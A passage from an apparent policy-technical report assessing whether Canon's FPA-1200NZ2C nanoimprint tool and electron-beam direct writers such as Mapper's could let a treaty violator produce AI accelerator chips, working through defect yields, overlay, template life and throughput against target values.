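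Accelerators also contain many copies of the same processor core, and the manufacturer can switch off the broken ones and sell the rest of the die. Suppose that cores cover 60% of the die, that a working chip can lose up to four of them, and that a flaw anywhere else is fatal. Twenty layers at 0.01 then leave about 52% of dies usable, compared with 20% without spare cores. At 0.02 the figure rises from 4% to 26%, and at 0.1 fewer than one die in ten thousand is usable even with spare cores. These proportions are invented for illustration, but they suggest that spare cores let a violator tolerate two or three times as many flaws, not ten times as many.

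Smaller dies help more, as the table shows. IEEE's 2023 edition suggests them, joined by advanced packaging, as a fallback for the whole industry if defect densities do not fall fast enough. This requires more packaging, which was already scarcer than advanced wafers in 2025. Each chiplet also needs some area for the links between dies, which the table leaves out.

A violator with immersion scanners could also use the non-optical tool only for the layers that scanners struggle most to print. The n in the formula then counts only those layers. Four such layers at 0.01 defects per cm² per layer would leave 72% of H100-sized dies intact, and one layer at 0.1 would leave 44%. Four passes on each of the 1,030 wafers would require a throughput of only 0.7 passes per hour. The yields above are upper limits because the scanners would add defects on the remaining layers, especially those that need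 several exposures.

### What makes it more damaging

The Poisson formula doesn't suit nanoimprint because it assumes that defects strike each die independently, whereas a template's flaws repeat at each press. Koch and Patel (2025), in *Nanoimprint Lithography*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, say that one undiscovered flaw of this kind can easily waste millions of dollars' worth of wafers. A die as large as the H100's fills nearly the whole 26 by 33 mm field, so one fatal flaw in the template would leave no working dies on any wafer until the fab replaced the template. If the field held eight chiplets, the same flaw would spoil one chiplet in eight.

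Memory makers can tolerate some repeating flaws. Sreenivasan describes a strategy in which a fab keeps using a template until it has about 5 such flaws per cm². At that density, an H100-sized logic die would have about 40 flaws in the same places every time.

A repeating flaw is easier to find than a random one because an inspector can see it by examining a single field, but the fab has to inspect often. If a particle fatally damages a template once every 1,000 wafers on average, and the fab inspects each template every 100 wafers and replaces it if necessary, about 5% of wafers are printed with a bad template on any given layer. Over twenty layers, only about 37% of wafers avoid bad templates entirely. This schedule already requires about 200 inspections for the training run's 1,030 wafers.

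Direct writing has no template to damage, but it suffers from shot noise. At the dose assumed earlier, 100 microcoulombs per cm², about 6.2 electrons land on each square nanometre, so a contact hole 10 nm on a side receives about 620. The random variation in that count is its square root, about 25 electrons or 4%. A resist five times as sensitive would cut the exposure time to a fifth, but each hole would receive only about 125 electrons and the variation would rise to 9%.

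Variation of a few percent matters because a die has so many holes. If one layer of an H100-sized die has ten billion holes, a limit of 0.01 fatal flaws per cm² allows an average of only 0.08 per die, so no more than about eight holes in a trillion may fail.

The 2022 edition of IEEE's roadmap describes the same problem in EUV lithography, where photons arrive at random. Missing and merged contact holes are much more common than a normal distribution would predict, and they increase exponentially as features shrink. The roadmap estimates that the dose has to rise about 50% for each 20% reduction in feature size to keep the same number of photochemical events in each feature. The same should apply to electrons, because a feature's area shrinks with the square of its width. An electron-beam tool would then have to write finer features more slowly to keep its defect rate down.

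### Logic requirements and memory requirements

The most useful published requirements are in a table by Sreenivasan, who worked for both the University of Texas at Austin and Canon's nanoimprint subsidiary. The table gives approximate requirements for production as of 2017, a few years before the first 5 nm chips.

| Requirement | Logic | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Defects per cm² | below 0.01 | below 1 to 10 |
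| Overlay | not stated | below 5 nm for flash, 3.5 nm for DRAM |

The defect figures count flaws larger than 10 nm. Memory tolerates 100 to 1,000 times as many as logic because flash chips consist largely of identical cells, and designers include spares to replace faulty ones. Much of a logic chip has no such spares. Sreenivasan reported about 1.1 defects per cm² for Canon's tool and concluded that logic would require at least a hundredfold reduction.

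Even 0.01 defects per cm² per layer is too high for a large accelerator, because twenty layers at that level would leave only about 20% of H100-sized dies free of defects. The requirement was probably set for smaller logic chips or for using the new tool on fewer layers.

No newer absolute figure was found in public sources. IEEE's 2023 edition gives only relative figures, with the 2022 level set to one. From about 2028, it expects logic makers to stack transistors instead of shrinking them, which would add many critical layers. Defects per EUV layer would then have to fall roughly tenfold with each generation, compared with 20% or less at present. The logic figure of 0.01 is therefore a historical benchmark, and more recent processes have probably needed a lower figure.

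Memory's tolerance matters for accelerators because high-bandwidth memory consists of stacked DRAM chips, and its supply may limit Huawei's accelerator output more than the supply of logic chips does. A tool with 1 defect per cm² and 3.5 nm overlay could not print the critical layers of an H100, but it might print DRAM layers and so relieve that shortage, though a violator would still need equipment to stack and connect the chips. A registry that used only logic requirements would miss such a tool.

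### Target values for testing a tool

In the table below, the logic overlay target is the on-product figure divided by √2, which gives the machine half of the total squared error. The outer limit is the full on-product figure, which would leave no room for any other error. For defects, the target density gives a 50% yield over twenty layers, and the outer limit gives 20% for large dies and 14% for chiplets. The memory row uses Sreenivasan's figures, with the two ends of his defect range as target and limit.

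| Product | Overlay target | Overlay limit | Defect target, per cm² per layer | Defect limit, per cm² per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm logic, 8.14 cm² die | 2.5 nm | 3.5 nm | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| 5 nm logic, 8.14 cm² die | 1.8 nm | 2.5 nm | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| 7 nm logic, 1 cm² chiplet | 2.5 nm | 3.5 nm | 0.035 | 0.1 |
| 5 nm logic, 1 cm² chiplet | 1.8 nm | 2.5 nm | 0.035 | 0.1 |
| DRAM | none published | 3.5 nm | 1 | 10 |

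The overlay figures are for mix-and-match overlay, unless one machine prints all the critical layers. The logic defect figures are inversely proportional to the number of layers the tool prints, so a tool that prints only four layers of an H100-sized die can have about 0.02 defects per cm² at the target and 0.05 at the limit.

A tool has to meet its overlay and defect figures on the same wafers, at the speed its maker claims. Sreenivasan warns that throughput figures for nanoimprint mean little without defect figures from the same process, because giving the resist more time to fill the template leaves fewer gaps. An electron-beam writer can also run faster at a lower dose, but this produces more random flaws.

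## Canon's FPA-1200NZ2C nanoimprint tool

Canon has published more test results for its nanoimprint machine than any rival has for theirs, so it is the natural first case to check against these targets. Koch and Patel call the FPA-1200NZ2C by far the most advanced tool of its kind and say that a Chinese competitor, Prinano, is much less mature. Canon got the technology in 2014 by buying Molecular Imprints, a University of Texas spinout (Asia Times, *Canon on cusp of nanoimprint chip-making revolution*, 2022). It began taking orders for the tool on 13 October 2023 (Mynavi News, *キヤノン、微細ロジック/メモリ向けナノインプリント半導体製造装置を商用化*, 2023).

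Canon's product page, *FPA-1200NZ2C*, lists a version with two printing stations as 2.7 m wide, 6.6 m long and 2.8 m high. From Canon's claim of a 90% power saving, Koch and Patel estimate that the machine draws about 100 kilowatts, against more than a megawatt for an EUV scanner. Its small size and low power draw would make it easier to hide, but the etching, deposition and cleaning equipment around it would need as much space and power as in any other fab.

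### One imprint, step by step

The tool prints one field of 26 by 33 mm, moves the wafer along and prints the next, roughly a hundred times per wafer. At the start of each cycle, an inkjet head inside the machine lays resist droplets on the field in a pattern matched to the circuit. Each droplet holds less than a picolitre (a trillionth of a litre), and the head makes a single pass lasting about a third of a second.

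The template then comes down onto the resist. Carbon dioxide behind it pushes its centre out by about 10 micrometres, so the centre touches the resist first. The bow relaxes as the rest of the template makes contact, which drives excess liquid outwards. *Metrology Requirements for Nanoimprint Lithography* (Resnick, 2026), a set of conference slides from Canon's American subsidiary, puts the contact pressure below a twentieth of an atmosphere. Capillary action, which also draws water up a thin tube, pulls the resist into the template's recesses.

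The tool aligns the template while the resist is still liquid. Microscopes view marks on the template and the wafer through the quartz, and the machine shifts the template sideways until the marks line up. Sixteen small actuators around the edge can also squeeze the template to correct its size and shape. For more complicated distortions, *A review of nanoimprint lithography for high-volume semiconductor device manufacturing* (Resnick and Choi, 2017) describes a laser and an array of tiny mirrors that warm chosen parts of the field so that the wafer expands there by the right amount. Half a second of heating fits within the time the resist needs to fill the template.

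A flash of ultraviolet light hardens the resist, and the tool lifts the template away in less than a tenth of a second. Koch and Patel put the cycle at about 1.3 seconds per field, plus 10% for measuring and exchanging wafers. A wafer with 100 fields therefore takes 143 seconds, or about 25 wafers per hour.

The time the resist takes to fill the mask's features limits the tool's throughput. Resnick and Choi calculated that a station needed a fill time of 1.1 seconds to reach 20 wafers per hour. If the tool hardens the resist too soon, the corners of some features stay empty. In their tests, the density of these non-fill defects stayed level as they shortened the fill time, until it reached 1.0 second. The largest features filled slowest, such as the alignment marks at the edge of the field, where the resist arrives last. Canon's engineers split these marks into narrow strips, which fill faster.

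Contact causes the other defects. Thin resist lines can collapse, and cleaning cannot undo the damage that a hard particle does to a template. Resnick and Choi found that the machine's own parts, including its ceramics and gas nozzles, shed particles. Canon polished, coated or heat-treated the parts and added a curtain of clean air around the wafer. By 2017 the tool was adding about one particle per 1,250 wafers.

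### Speed per station and per cluster

Each station holds one template and prints one wafer at a time. Canon groups stations into clusters, and most of its published speeds are for a cluster of four. Resnick and Choi list 60 wafers per hour in 2016, 68 soon afterwards with a fill time of 1.2 seconds, and up to 80 in 2017. In *High volume semiconductor manufacturing using nanoimprint lithography* (2018), Hamaya, Seki and colleagues reported up to 90 by dispensing resist for several fields at a time. Koch and Patel say Canon markets the cluster at 100 wafers per hour. These figures amount to a rise from 15 to 25 wafers per hour for each station.

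The standard version is slower. Mynavi News reported at the launch that it has two stations, with four optional, and a throughput of about 40 wafers per hour, which fits 20 per station. A registry entry that gave the model but not the number of stations could be wrong about throughput by a factor of two, because an owner could order the four-station version under the same model name.

Either version is far faster than a treaty violation requires. A single station making 20 passes per hour could complete the 20,600 critical-layer passes needed for the training run described earlier in 43 days, running continuously. Two four-station clusters, each making 90 passes per hour, would exceed the 166 per hour that Huawei's 2026 target requires. Real production speeds would be lower, but even a quarter of the advertised rate would be plenty for the training run.

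These speeds are a poor guide to how many working dies the tool produces. The run at 68 wafers per hour used 25 wafers and a test template with lines 30 nm wide. The template started with about 3 defects per cm², and the density rose by 1.5 per cm² over the run, which is 150 times the limit for a large logic die. The tool did not cause most of the defects. The wafers had been prepared at one site and shipped overseas, and the inspection traced 61% of the defects to the underlying layer and only 0.8% to poor filling.

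### Overlay on test wafers and device wafers

Canon's overlay results have improved steadily. All the figures in the table are for mix-and-match overlay.

| Published | Overlay | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 4.0 nm | Average of three test wafers, lower layer from an immersion scanner | Resnick and Choi |
| 2018 | 3.4 nm | Best reported result on the four-station model | Hamaya and colleagues |
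| 2026 | 2.4 nm in one direction, 2.2 nm in the other | Average over test wafers, lower layer from an immersion scanner, 96 points per field | Resnick |
| Current product page | 4 nm or less | Specification for buyers | Canon |

A label on Resnick's plot suggests that Canon made the measurement behind the 2026 figures in December 2021. If so, it has shown no better result in more than four years. The best single wafer reached 2.2 and 2.1 nm.

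At the 2.4 nm reported at a conference, the tool falls just within the 2.5 nm limit for both 7 nm and 5 nm logic. At its specified 4 nm, it misses both. The specification is what the maker will guarantee on every machine, while the conference result is what its own engineers achieved with care. A state that assigned good engineers to one machine might get close to the conference result.

A tool that only just meets an overlay limit leaves almost no room for other errors. Errors add as squares, so at the 7 nm node, where the limit is 3.5 nm, a tool with an overlay error of 2.42 nm leaves √(3.5² − 2.42²), or 2.5 nm, for everything else. At the 5 nm node, where the limit is 2.5 nm, it leaves √(2.5² − 2.42²), or about 0.6 nm, which no fab could meet.

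A violator could improve overlay by printing all the critical layers on the same machine. Hamaya and colleagues reported single-machine overlay of 2.1 nm in one direction and 1.9 nm in the other, close to the 5 nm target. Engineers cannot measure this the way they would on a scanner, because the tool cannot imprint a second pattern over hardened resist. They have to take the wafer out, etch it and put it back. According to Resnick, Canon's templates have features within about 1 nm of their designed positions, so the templates for two layers would be mismatched by about 1.4 nm if their errors are independent. If the published figure does not already include this mismatch, the total overlay error is about 2.5 nm.

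Results from real devices are scarce. Resnick and Choi corrected a bow-shaped distortion on one device wafer to within 1.3 nm, but that tested a single correction, not total overlay. The best evidence comes from the American memory maker Micron. *Nanoimprint lithography coming into its own*, a report by the optics society SPIE on its 2024 lithography conference, covers a talk by Tomohiro Iwaki of Micron Memory Japan on using the tool for DRAM. Iwaki said the tool could already meet the general overlay requirements for the tightest lines, which repeat every 40 nm. He also described "blowouts", places where the pattern appears to have burst, and suspected that misalignment with earlier layers and tight overlay margins caused them. They appeared at only a few spots in a typical layout, and he thought layout changes would reduce or remove them.

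DRAM overlay requirements have tightened since 2017, when the published limit was 3.5 nm. In *Nanoimprint performance improvements for high volume semiconductor device manufacturing*, Shudo, Torii and colleagues (2024) put the overlay budget for the most demanding DRAM layers at 15 to 20% of the half-pitch, or 2.1 to 2.8 nm at 14 nm. Canon's average of 2.4 nm falls within that range, but its product specification does not.

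Koch and Patel say the tool's overlay is about four times too large. They do not give their comparison figure, but a 4 nm specification would be four times too large if leading chipmakers need a machine rated at about 1 nm. They attribute the problem to the tool's design, which has one wafer stage and reads only the alignment marks at the corners of each field. ASML's scanners have two stages, so they can measure one wafer while printing another, and they read about ten times as many marks. Koch and Patel think the problem is solvable, though perhaps only with major changes to the machine.

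### Defects and template life

Canon's best published defect figure is also on Resnick's slides. Over five months, engineers took 32 measurements using a test template with a device-like pattern, and the highest was 0.030 defects per cm². The chart appears to cover only random defects, which come mainly from poor filling and collapsed lines. Resnick says this stability meets the level for mass production of 3D NAND, the stacked flash memory in solid-state drives.

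This is about 37 times better than the density Sreenivasan reported in 2017, if the two figures are comparable. However, the template's lines were 20 to 30 nm wide, while Canon claims a minimum of 14 nm for the tool. Narrower lines collapse more easily and smaller flaws can break them, so the defect density for a 5 nm layer would probably be higher.

At 0.03 defects per cm² per layer, H100-sized dies have a yield of 0.8%, or an average of half a working die per wafer. The training run would then take about 68,000 wafers, more than Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to process in a month at 7 nm and finer. Three four-station clusters could supply the required 220 passes per hour, but nobody could hide a production line of that size.

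Flaws on the template add to this. Canon's target is for a station to add no more than one particle defect every 2,500 wafers, and Resnick says that several stations now achieve it. He gives a template's life as 80 lots, or 2,000 wafers at the usual 25 per lot, with an increase of 0.1 in defect density. At the target rate, a template picks up 0.8 flaws on average over 2,000 wafers, so it probably has one by the time Canon considers it worn out. Over a field of 8.6 cm², that average is 0.09 flaws per cm², which agrees with Resnick's 0.1.

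Memory can tolerate one such flaw, but a logic die that fills the field cannot. If templates are inspected every 100 wafers and develop one flaw every 2,500, about 2% of wafers would be printed with a flawed template on any one layer, and about 67% would complete all twenty layers without this happening. That would be tolerable, but the estimate depends on Canon's numbers.

Customers trying out the machine report much shorter template lives, according to Koch and Patel. They say a template lasts about 50 wafers because nanometre-scale features break off under repeated pressing, which damages the pattern and leaves a loose particle. Among earlier results, Resnick and Choi cite a life of 325 wafers at 1.1 defects per cm², and Hamaya and colleagues reported up to 125 lots, or about 3,100 wafers, on a test template of contact holes. Some of this spread must come from differences in the pattern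 and in how many defects the user accepts before discarding a template. Templates may also last longer at Canon than in a customer's fab. Neither side has published its test conditions in detail, so the customers' figure is the safer guide to ordinary production.

### Where templates come from

A fab needs many copies of each template, and Koch and Patel say that writing every one with an electron beam would be far too slow. An electron-beam mask writer draws only the master, at full size, which they say takes at least eight hours. A special imprint machine then copies the master onto quartz blanks and, in their account, copies those copies to make the working templates that print wafers.

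Canon makes the machine that copies templates, the FPA-1100NR2. Resnick says that one is at a plant of Dai Nippon Printing (DNP), the Japanese company that develops templates with Canon, and another is at Canon's site in Utsunomiya. The machine's target speed is four templates per hour. Canon compared three copies of the same master and found that they differed from one another by less than 0.5 nm.

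Koch and Patel think that making masters for the most advanced chips would require the best mask writer available, because a template carries features of about 20 nm, while an optical mask needs nothing finer than 40 nm. Resnick's results are a little more encouraging for a violator. The mask writer that made his masters was eight years old and placed features to within about 1 nm in the better of two examples, although these patterns were also 20 to 30 nm wide.

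Finding flaws in the templates is the harder problem. Resnick reports that electron-beam inspection has enough resolution to check templates but is too slow, while optical inspection is fast enough but lacks the resolution. Repair works on 32 nm patterns but is largely untested on finer ones. Koch and Patel calculate that a fab would need four inspection machines for every four-station cluster, because inspecting a template takes about as long as the template lasts in use.

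A violator could try to avoid inspection by discarding templates early. If a template develops a fatal flaw once every 50 wafers on average, and the fab replaces it after every 5 wafers without inspecting it, about 5% of wafers would meet a bad template on each layer and 37% would get through twenty layers. Leaving random defects aside, the training run would take about 1,400 wafers and 5,600 templates, which one copying machine could make in roughly eight weeks at its target speed. No commercial fab would accept the cost, but a state might. The plan assumes that the copies are clean when they arrive. It would also need far more quartz blanks than any research programme would, and inspectors could notice the difference.

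DNP is preparing to supply finer templates. *Development status of nanoimprint templates for advanced semiconductor devices* (Nagai, 2025) describes DNP's work on resolution and defects as bringing its templates up to the requirements of advanced manufacturing. Tom's Hardware reports that DNP claims a template for 1.4 nm-class logic and plans mass production in 2027. The lines on the template are several times wider than 1.4 nm. Canon associates 10 nm lines with the 2 nm generation. Tom's Hardware adds that whether imprinting can meet the defect, overlay and speed requirements of high-volume logic remains an open question. A finer template would help with none of these and would probably be harder to keep free of defects.

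### Who has the tool, and what they use it for

Canon (2017) announced that it had supplied an FPA-1200NZ2C to the Yokkaichi plant of Toshiba Memory, now called Kioxia, and described this as a significant step towards mass production. Toshiba had said in 2016 that it would make flash memory with nanoimprint, and Canon hoped to see mass production by 2019. Asia Times reported in late 2022 that the equipment was in place but not in production, and that Kioxia planned to start in 2025.

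*Canon finds first customer for nanoimprint tool* (van Gerven, 2024) dates the first official sale to September 2024. The buyer was the Texas Institute for Electronics, a consortium of governments, chip companies and research institutions that the University of Texas at Austin supports. Canon (2024) said that the institute would use the machine for research and prototypes, and that it offers open access to its facilities. This makes the institute an awkward owner for a treaty to deal with, because its research tool, unlike a university's electron-beam writer, runs at the same speed as one in a factory.

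Sales also understate how many machines exist. A chart in Resnick's slides tracks particles in nine tools up to 2023, before the first official sale, though some may be Canon's own development machines. Van Gerven says in *Nanoimprint lithography won't compete with EUV anytime soon* (2025) that Canon wanted to sell 10 to 20 tools a year within two to four years.

Koch and Patel reported in October 2025 that the memory makers Kioxia and Micron were still testing the tool, either in their research fabs or by running wafers with Canon, and that both kept raising the same complaints at conferences about defects and the cost and lifetime of templates. Both companies have good reason to want the tool to work because it would be cheaper than EUV. Resnick thanks Intel and DNP for supplying data, so Intel also has some connection with the programme.

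We found no public report of a fab using the machine for volume production in 2026. In March, Resnick still wrote that defects would decide how the technology gets used in production. Canon's own announcements have turned to other products. Canon (2026) introduced a way of flattening wafers that borrows from nanoimprint. The machine jets liquid onto the wafer, presses a blank glass plate on it and hardens the film. Canon aims to sell the equipment in 2027. It prints no pattern, but an inspector could easily mistake it for the nanoimprint tool. In November, *Canon возвращается в большую игру* (2026) reported that Canon would begin selling its first new argon-fluoride optical scanner in 24 years, for memory chips and older processes. The scanner has the same 4 nm overlay specification as the nanoimprint tool and prints up to 235 wafers per hour. A fab that needs only 4 nm overlay, on features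 the scanner can resolve, has little reason to choose nanoimprint.

### The "5 nm-class" claim

Canon says that the tool can print lines 14 nm wide, "equivalent to the 5-nm-node", and expects better templates to bring this down to 10 nm. AnandTech calculates that 14 nm lines allow metal wiring that repeats about every 26 nm, which suits a 5 nm-class process and matches what ASML's standard EUV scanners can do. Canon's claim is therefore reasonable about resolution, but Canon gives no defect density or yield at that width alongside it.

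Even the resolution may be optimistic for production. Resnick's template measurements go no finer than 17 nm holes and 19 nm lines. Koch and Patel report that customers have said at conferences that templates are too rough to print lines below 20 nm directly. These customers would instead print a coarser pattern and double it with extra deposition and etching steps, as fabs already do with immersion scanners. That would remove much of the benefit of printing each layer in one pass.

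Sander Hofman of ASML, which sells the competing machines, makes a broader criticism, quoted in Innovation Origins. He argues that the mechanical process is slow and distorts the wafer slightly, so that layers align badly and chips fail. The published figures only partly support him. Forty passes per hour is slow for a factory that has to pay for its equipment, but not for a violator. Canon has also roughly halved its overlay error since 2015, when it was just below 5 nm. Hofman is right that defects matter more in logic than in memory, and he expects the tool to be used in 3D NAND and in photonics, where patterns need little alignment.

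### The tool against the target values

The table compares Canon's best average overlay, 2.4 nm, and its highest measured defect density, 0.03 per cm², with the targets for twenty critical layers. Both Canon figures come from test wafers.

| Product | Overlay | Defects |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm logic, 8.14 cm² die | Meets the target | Three times the limit |
| 5 nm logic, 8.14 cm² die | Within the limit, misses the target | Three times the limit |
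| 7 nm logic, 1 cm² chiplet | Meets the target | Meets the target |
| 5 nm logic, 1 cm² chiplet | Within the limit, misses the target | Meets the target, but on lines that are too coarse |
| DRAM | Within the 2024 budget of 2.1 to 2.8 nm | Far below the target |

Defects prevent the tool from making large 7 nm dies. At 5 nm, overlay would also rule it out, even for chiplets, unless a single machine printed every critical layer. If judged by its guaranteed overlay of 4 nm, the tool would fail every row of the table.

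The rows that the tool passes are the ones that matter for a treaty. With 1 cm² chiplets at this defect density, the training run would need only 2.5 passes per hour, though a violator would still have to package the chiplets. DRAM could be more important, given Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Iwaki told SPIE's 2024 conference that Micron still had to verify the defect levels, so the DRAM result also comes only from test wafers.

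Large dies become possible again if the tool prints only a few layers and immersion scanners print the rest. With four nanoimprint layers at 0.03 defects per cm² each, about 38% of H100-sized dies would survive those layers, and the training run would need less than one pass per hour. Koch and Patel doubt that this would be economical, but they think SMIC or a Huawei affiliate might try the tool anyway for lack of an alternative. Such a chipmaker already has the scanners and would use the tool only for its most difficult layers, which now take up to four exposures each.

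## Electron-beam direct writing from one beam to Mapper's thousands

An electron-beam writer has no template, so it escapes the wear and repeating flaws that hold back Canon's machine. Its weakness is speed. For one wafer pass, the exposure time is

t = D × A / I

where D is the dose (the charge the resist needs per unit area), A is the area the beam has to expose, and I is the beam current. A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm². If the pattern covers 30% of it and the resist needs 100 microcoulombs per cm², the beam has to deliver about 21,200 microcoulombs. At 100 nanoamperes that takes 212,000 seconds, or two and a half days. (The four days given earlier for a laboratory writer assumed that the pattern covered half the wafer.) One pass per hour needs 5.9 microamperes (µA), nearly sixty times the current. On the same assumptions, the training run of 10^26 operations needs 20 µA for its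 3.4 passes per hour, and the Huawei target needs about 1 milliampere for its 166.

### What the formula leaves out

Writing a wafer takes longer than the exposure time because the wafer also has to be moved. Lenses can steer the beam accurately only across a small field, after which a motorised stage must shift the wafer and come to rest. In the high-resolution mode of the JBX-8100FS, a writer described by JEOL USA, the field is about 100 micrometres wide, and a wafer contains about seven million such fields. If each move took a tenth of a second, the moves alone would take eight days. With fields a millimetre wide they would take two hours, but the writing would be somewhat less accurate.

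The beam also has to settle after each jump within a field. With the ten billion contact holes per die assumed earlier and 63 dies per wafer, even 100 nanoseconds of settling per hole adds more than 17 hours per wafer.

The dose needed to clear the resist also depends strongly on the material beneath it and on the voltage that accelerates the electrons (Hougs, 2025). A writing time quoted for one resist on bare silicon may therefore be wrong for a wafer that already carries metal.

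A machine with many beams usually sweeps all of them over the whole wafer and cuts off those over blank areas. Its writing time therefore does not depend on the pattern, but the A in the formula becomes the full 707 cm², and one pass per hour needs about 20 µA instead of 6 µA. Platzgummer, Klein and Loeschner (2013), in *Electron multibeam technology for mask and wafer writing*, estimate that 100 wafers per hour would take more than 2 mA. The formula gives almost exactly 2 mA for the full area at 100 µC/cm².

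### Why finer features take longer

Raising the current to write faster also blurs the beam, because electrons repel one another. In a dense beam they push their neighbours sideways and also change one another's speed, which makes the lenses focus them at slightly different heights. Both effects widen the spot on the wafer. *MAPPER*, a 2008 paper by Slot, Wieland and colleagues from the Dutch company Mapper Lithography, gives 0.2 µA as the usual maximum for a beam that has to resolve 45 nm. An electron microscope typically uses 0.015 µA. Even at 45 nm, a fairly coarse resolution, one pass per hour on the 30% pattern would take about thirty beams, and a finer beam has to carry less current.

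Finer features also need a higher dose to limit shot noise. Slot and colleagues allowed shot noise to vary the dose on each 45 nm square by 5% at three standard deviations, which takes roughly 4,000 electrons per square, or 30 microcoulombs per cm². Canon associates a 14 nm line width with 5 nm chips, and a square that wide would need about 310 microcoulombs per cm² to collect as many electrons.

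Donald Tennant noticed the combined effect in the mid-1990s, when he surveyed a wide range of lithography techniques. Tennant's law states that the area a direct-writing tool can pattern per second is proportional to the fifth power of its resolution:

A_t = k_T × R^5

With R in nanometres, k_T was about 4.3 per cubic nanometre per second in 1995. A tool of that period would have needed about 19 days to cover a 300 mm wafer at 100 nm resolution, and 32 times as long, or about 20 months, at 50 nm.

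*Will stochastics be the ultimate limiter for nanopatterning?* offers an explanation of the exponent. Two of the five powers are geometry, because halving the feature size quadruples the number of spots to write. The other three come from the volume of resist in each spot. Electrons cause chemical events in the resist, and a spot prints reliably only if enough events happen inside it. Suppose that a spot fails when its count falls below a fraction f of the average N, and that the fab wants this to be an m-standard-deviation event. Then N − m√N = fN, which gives

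N = (m / (1 − f))²

*Will stochastics be the ultimate limiter for nanopatterning?* uses the example of one failure in a billion, for which m is 6 and, with f at 0.5, each spot needs 144 events on average. The large die discussed earlier could tolerate only about eight failed holes in a trillion, which raises m to about 6.7 and N to about 180. Given the excess of missing holes described earlier, 180 is probably too low. N does not depend on the size of the spot, so in a spot half as wide and half as deep, which has an eighth of the volume, the beam has to deposit energy eight times as densely.

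The three powers hold only where random variation already limits the dose. The constant k_T rises as electron sources and resists improve, but Semiconductor Engineering's *Tennant's Law, Part 2* notes that it has never risen nearly fast enough to offset the fifth power. Adding beams does not escape the law either, because many beams can share the extra spots but must still supply eight times the charge per unit volume, and repulsion between electrons limits how much each beam can carry.

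### What one beam achieves today

Commercial single-beam writers have fine resolution. Lapedus's *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool* describes a 100-kilovolt machine from the German company Raith with a resolution below 5 nm, and JEOL says that a beam a few nanometres across can reliably pattern features well below 10 nm.

Both machines have one mode for resolution and another for throughput, and the two modes differ greatly. JEOL's scan engine runs at 125 million steps per second. If each step exposes a square 10 nm wide, the machine covers 0.000125 cm² per second and takes about 20 days to write 30% of a wafer, not counting stage movement. At that speed, with a resist that needs 100 microcoulombs per cm², it could use only 12.5 nanoamperes of beam current. To use 100 nanoamperes, it would have to write squares about 28 nm wide, which would cut the time to two and a half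 days.

This agrees with the little that manufacturers say about output. *MAPPER* (Stegemann, 2018), a set of slides from a workshop at the French research institute CEA-Leti, gives fewer than 25 full wafers a month for a traditional writer, or at most one pass every 29 hours (0.03 per hour). Stegemann worked for Mapper, which was selling a rival machine and so had reason to understate that figure, but the formula gives an even lower one, about twelve wafers a month.

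Some writers shape the beam into rectangles and expose each one at once, which cuts the number of jumps. Vistec, another German manufacturer, combines this with a technique that prints a repeated cell in a single flash. It offers its machines for 300 mm wafers and recommends them for making many designs in small numbers. Shaping saves settling time but does not reduce the charge the resist needs. The shaped-beam mask writers that Platzgummer and colleagues describe as the most advanced of 2013 averaged a current of about 0.1 µA, the same as in the two-and-a-half-day example.

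### Mapper: from 110 beams to 65,000

Mapper kept its beams apart to reduce the repulsion between electrons. Its design split the output of one electron source into 13,000 beams, each with its own tiny lenses, so that the beams never crossed at a common point. Each carried about 12 nanoamperes, for a total of roughly 150 µA on the wafer. The beams formed a slit 26 mm wide, the width of an optical scanner's field, and the wafer passed beneath them while each beam swept from side to side over 2 micrometres. Each beam had its own switch, controlled by light pulses from outside the machine. The pulses hit a small detector beside the beam, which let the beam through or deflected it into a stop.

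Supplying the pattern data was as demanding as supplying the electrons. Slot and colleagues divided each field into 1.7 × 10^14 pixels, each 2.25 nm wide, to place line edges accurately. Writing a field in 1.7 seconds meant sending the machine about 10^14 pixels per second.

Mapper's choice of voltage was determined by overlay, because the beams heat the wafer and make it expand. The industry's overlay budget at 45 nm was then 8 nm, and a rise of a tenth of a degree widens a 300 mm silicon wafer by nearly 80 nm. A current of 150 µA deposited 0.75 watts in the wafer at Mapper's 5 kilovolts, but would have deposited 15 watts at 100 kilovolts.

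Mapper's design called for more than ten wafers an hour at 45 nm half-pitch. By 2007 the company had built a demonstrator that wrote with 110 beams on a stationary piece of silicon 15 mm square. Misalignment kept 11 of the beams off the sample, 25 more were out of focus and two had broken optical fibres. The other 72 drew clean 45 nm lines. In a later test on 40 nm lines the beams matched one another well, but line width within a single beam varied by 7 nm, more than the 4 nm allowed. Slot and colleagues attributed this to a spot size of 45 nm, larger than the 31 nm the design required. Their results fit a dose of 65 microcoulombs per cm², more than twice the planned 30. At that dose a 150 µA machine would write about seven wafers an hour instead of fifteen.

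Mapper's plans had grown by 2013. According to Platzgummer and colleagues, it wanted to split each of about 13,200 beams into 49, for a total of some 650,000, and to group ten machines to approach 100 wafers per hour. The machine it delivered, the FLX-1200, had 65,000 beams and was installed at CEA-Leti in Grenoble. The abstract of *Performance validation of Mapper's FLX-1200* (2019) gives it a throughput of one 300 mm wafer per hour and patterns down to the 28 nm generation.

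Mapper's other statements are more cautious. Stegemann's slides describe the machine as "getting close to" a full wafer in 60 minutes and list it for logic down to the 40 nm generation. Only a later model with over a million beams would reach 28 nm. In August 2017 Mapper's engineers estimated 85 minutes per wafer, based on the beam current they had reached. A standard test at Leti took just under an hour to expose 100 fields, each 5 mm square, which together cover 25 cm², or less than 4% of the wafer. However, a machine that sweeps the whole wafer may need about as long for scattered fields as for full coverage. The best supported figure is therefore the 85-minute estimate, or about 0.7 passes per hour.

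Accuracy fell well short of what a critical layer needs. On lines with a 42 nm half-pitch, line width varied by 8 nm and edge roughness was 5 nm. Mapper's engineers reported that the machine could achieve 15 nm overlay if they corrected for the distortion of the scanner it had to match and calibrated the mirrors used to track the stage. Another set of measurements gave 25 nm.

By then Mapper had turned to small markets. Stegemann's slides propose unique identity codes for security chips, optical filters for image sensors, and spare parts for equipment more than twenty years old. Innovation Origins' *ASML rescues Mapper Delft for further innovation in the Netherlands* reports that Mapper went bankrupt at the end of 2018. A month later ASML (2019) announced that it would buy Mapper's patents and other intellectual property and offer jobs to its development and assembly staff. ASML already made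 electron-beam inspection equipment through Hermes Microvision, which it had bought in 2016. ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, said that Mapper used electron beams differently from ASML, and that not all the staff would keep working with the technology.

### KLA's reflective system

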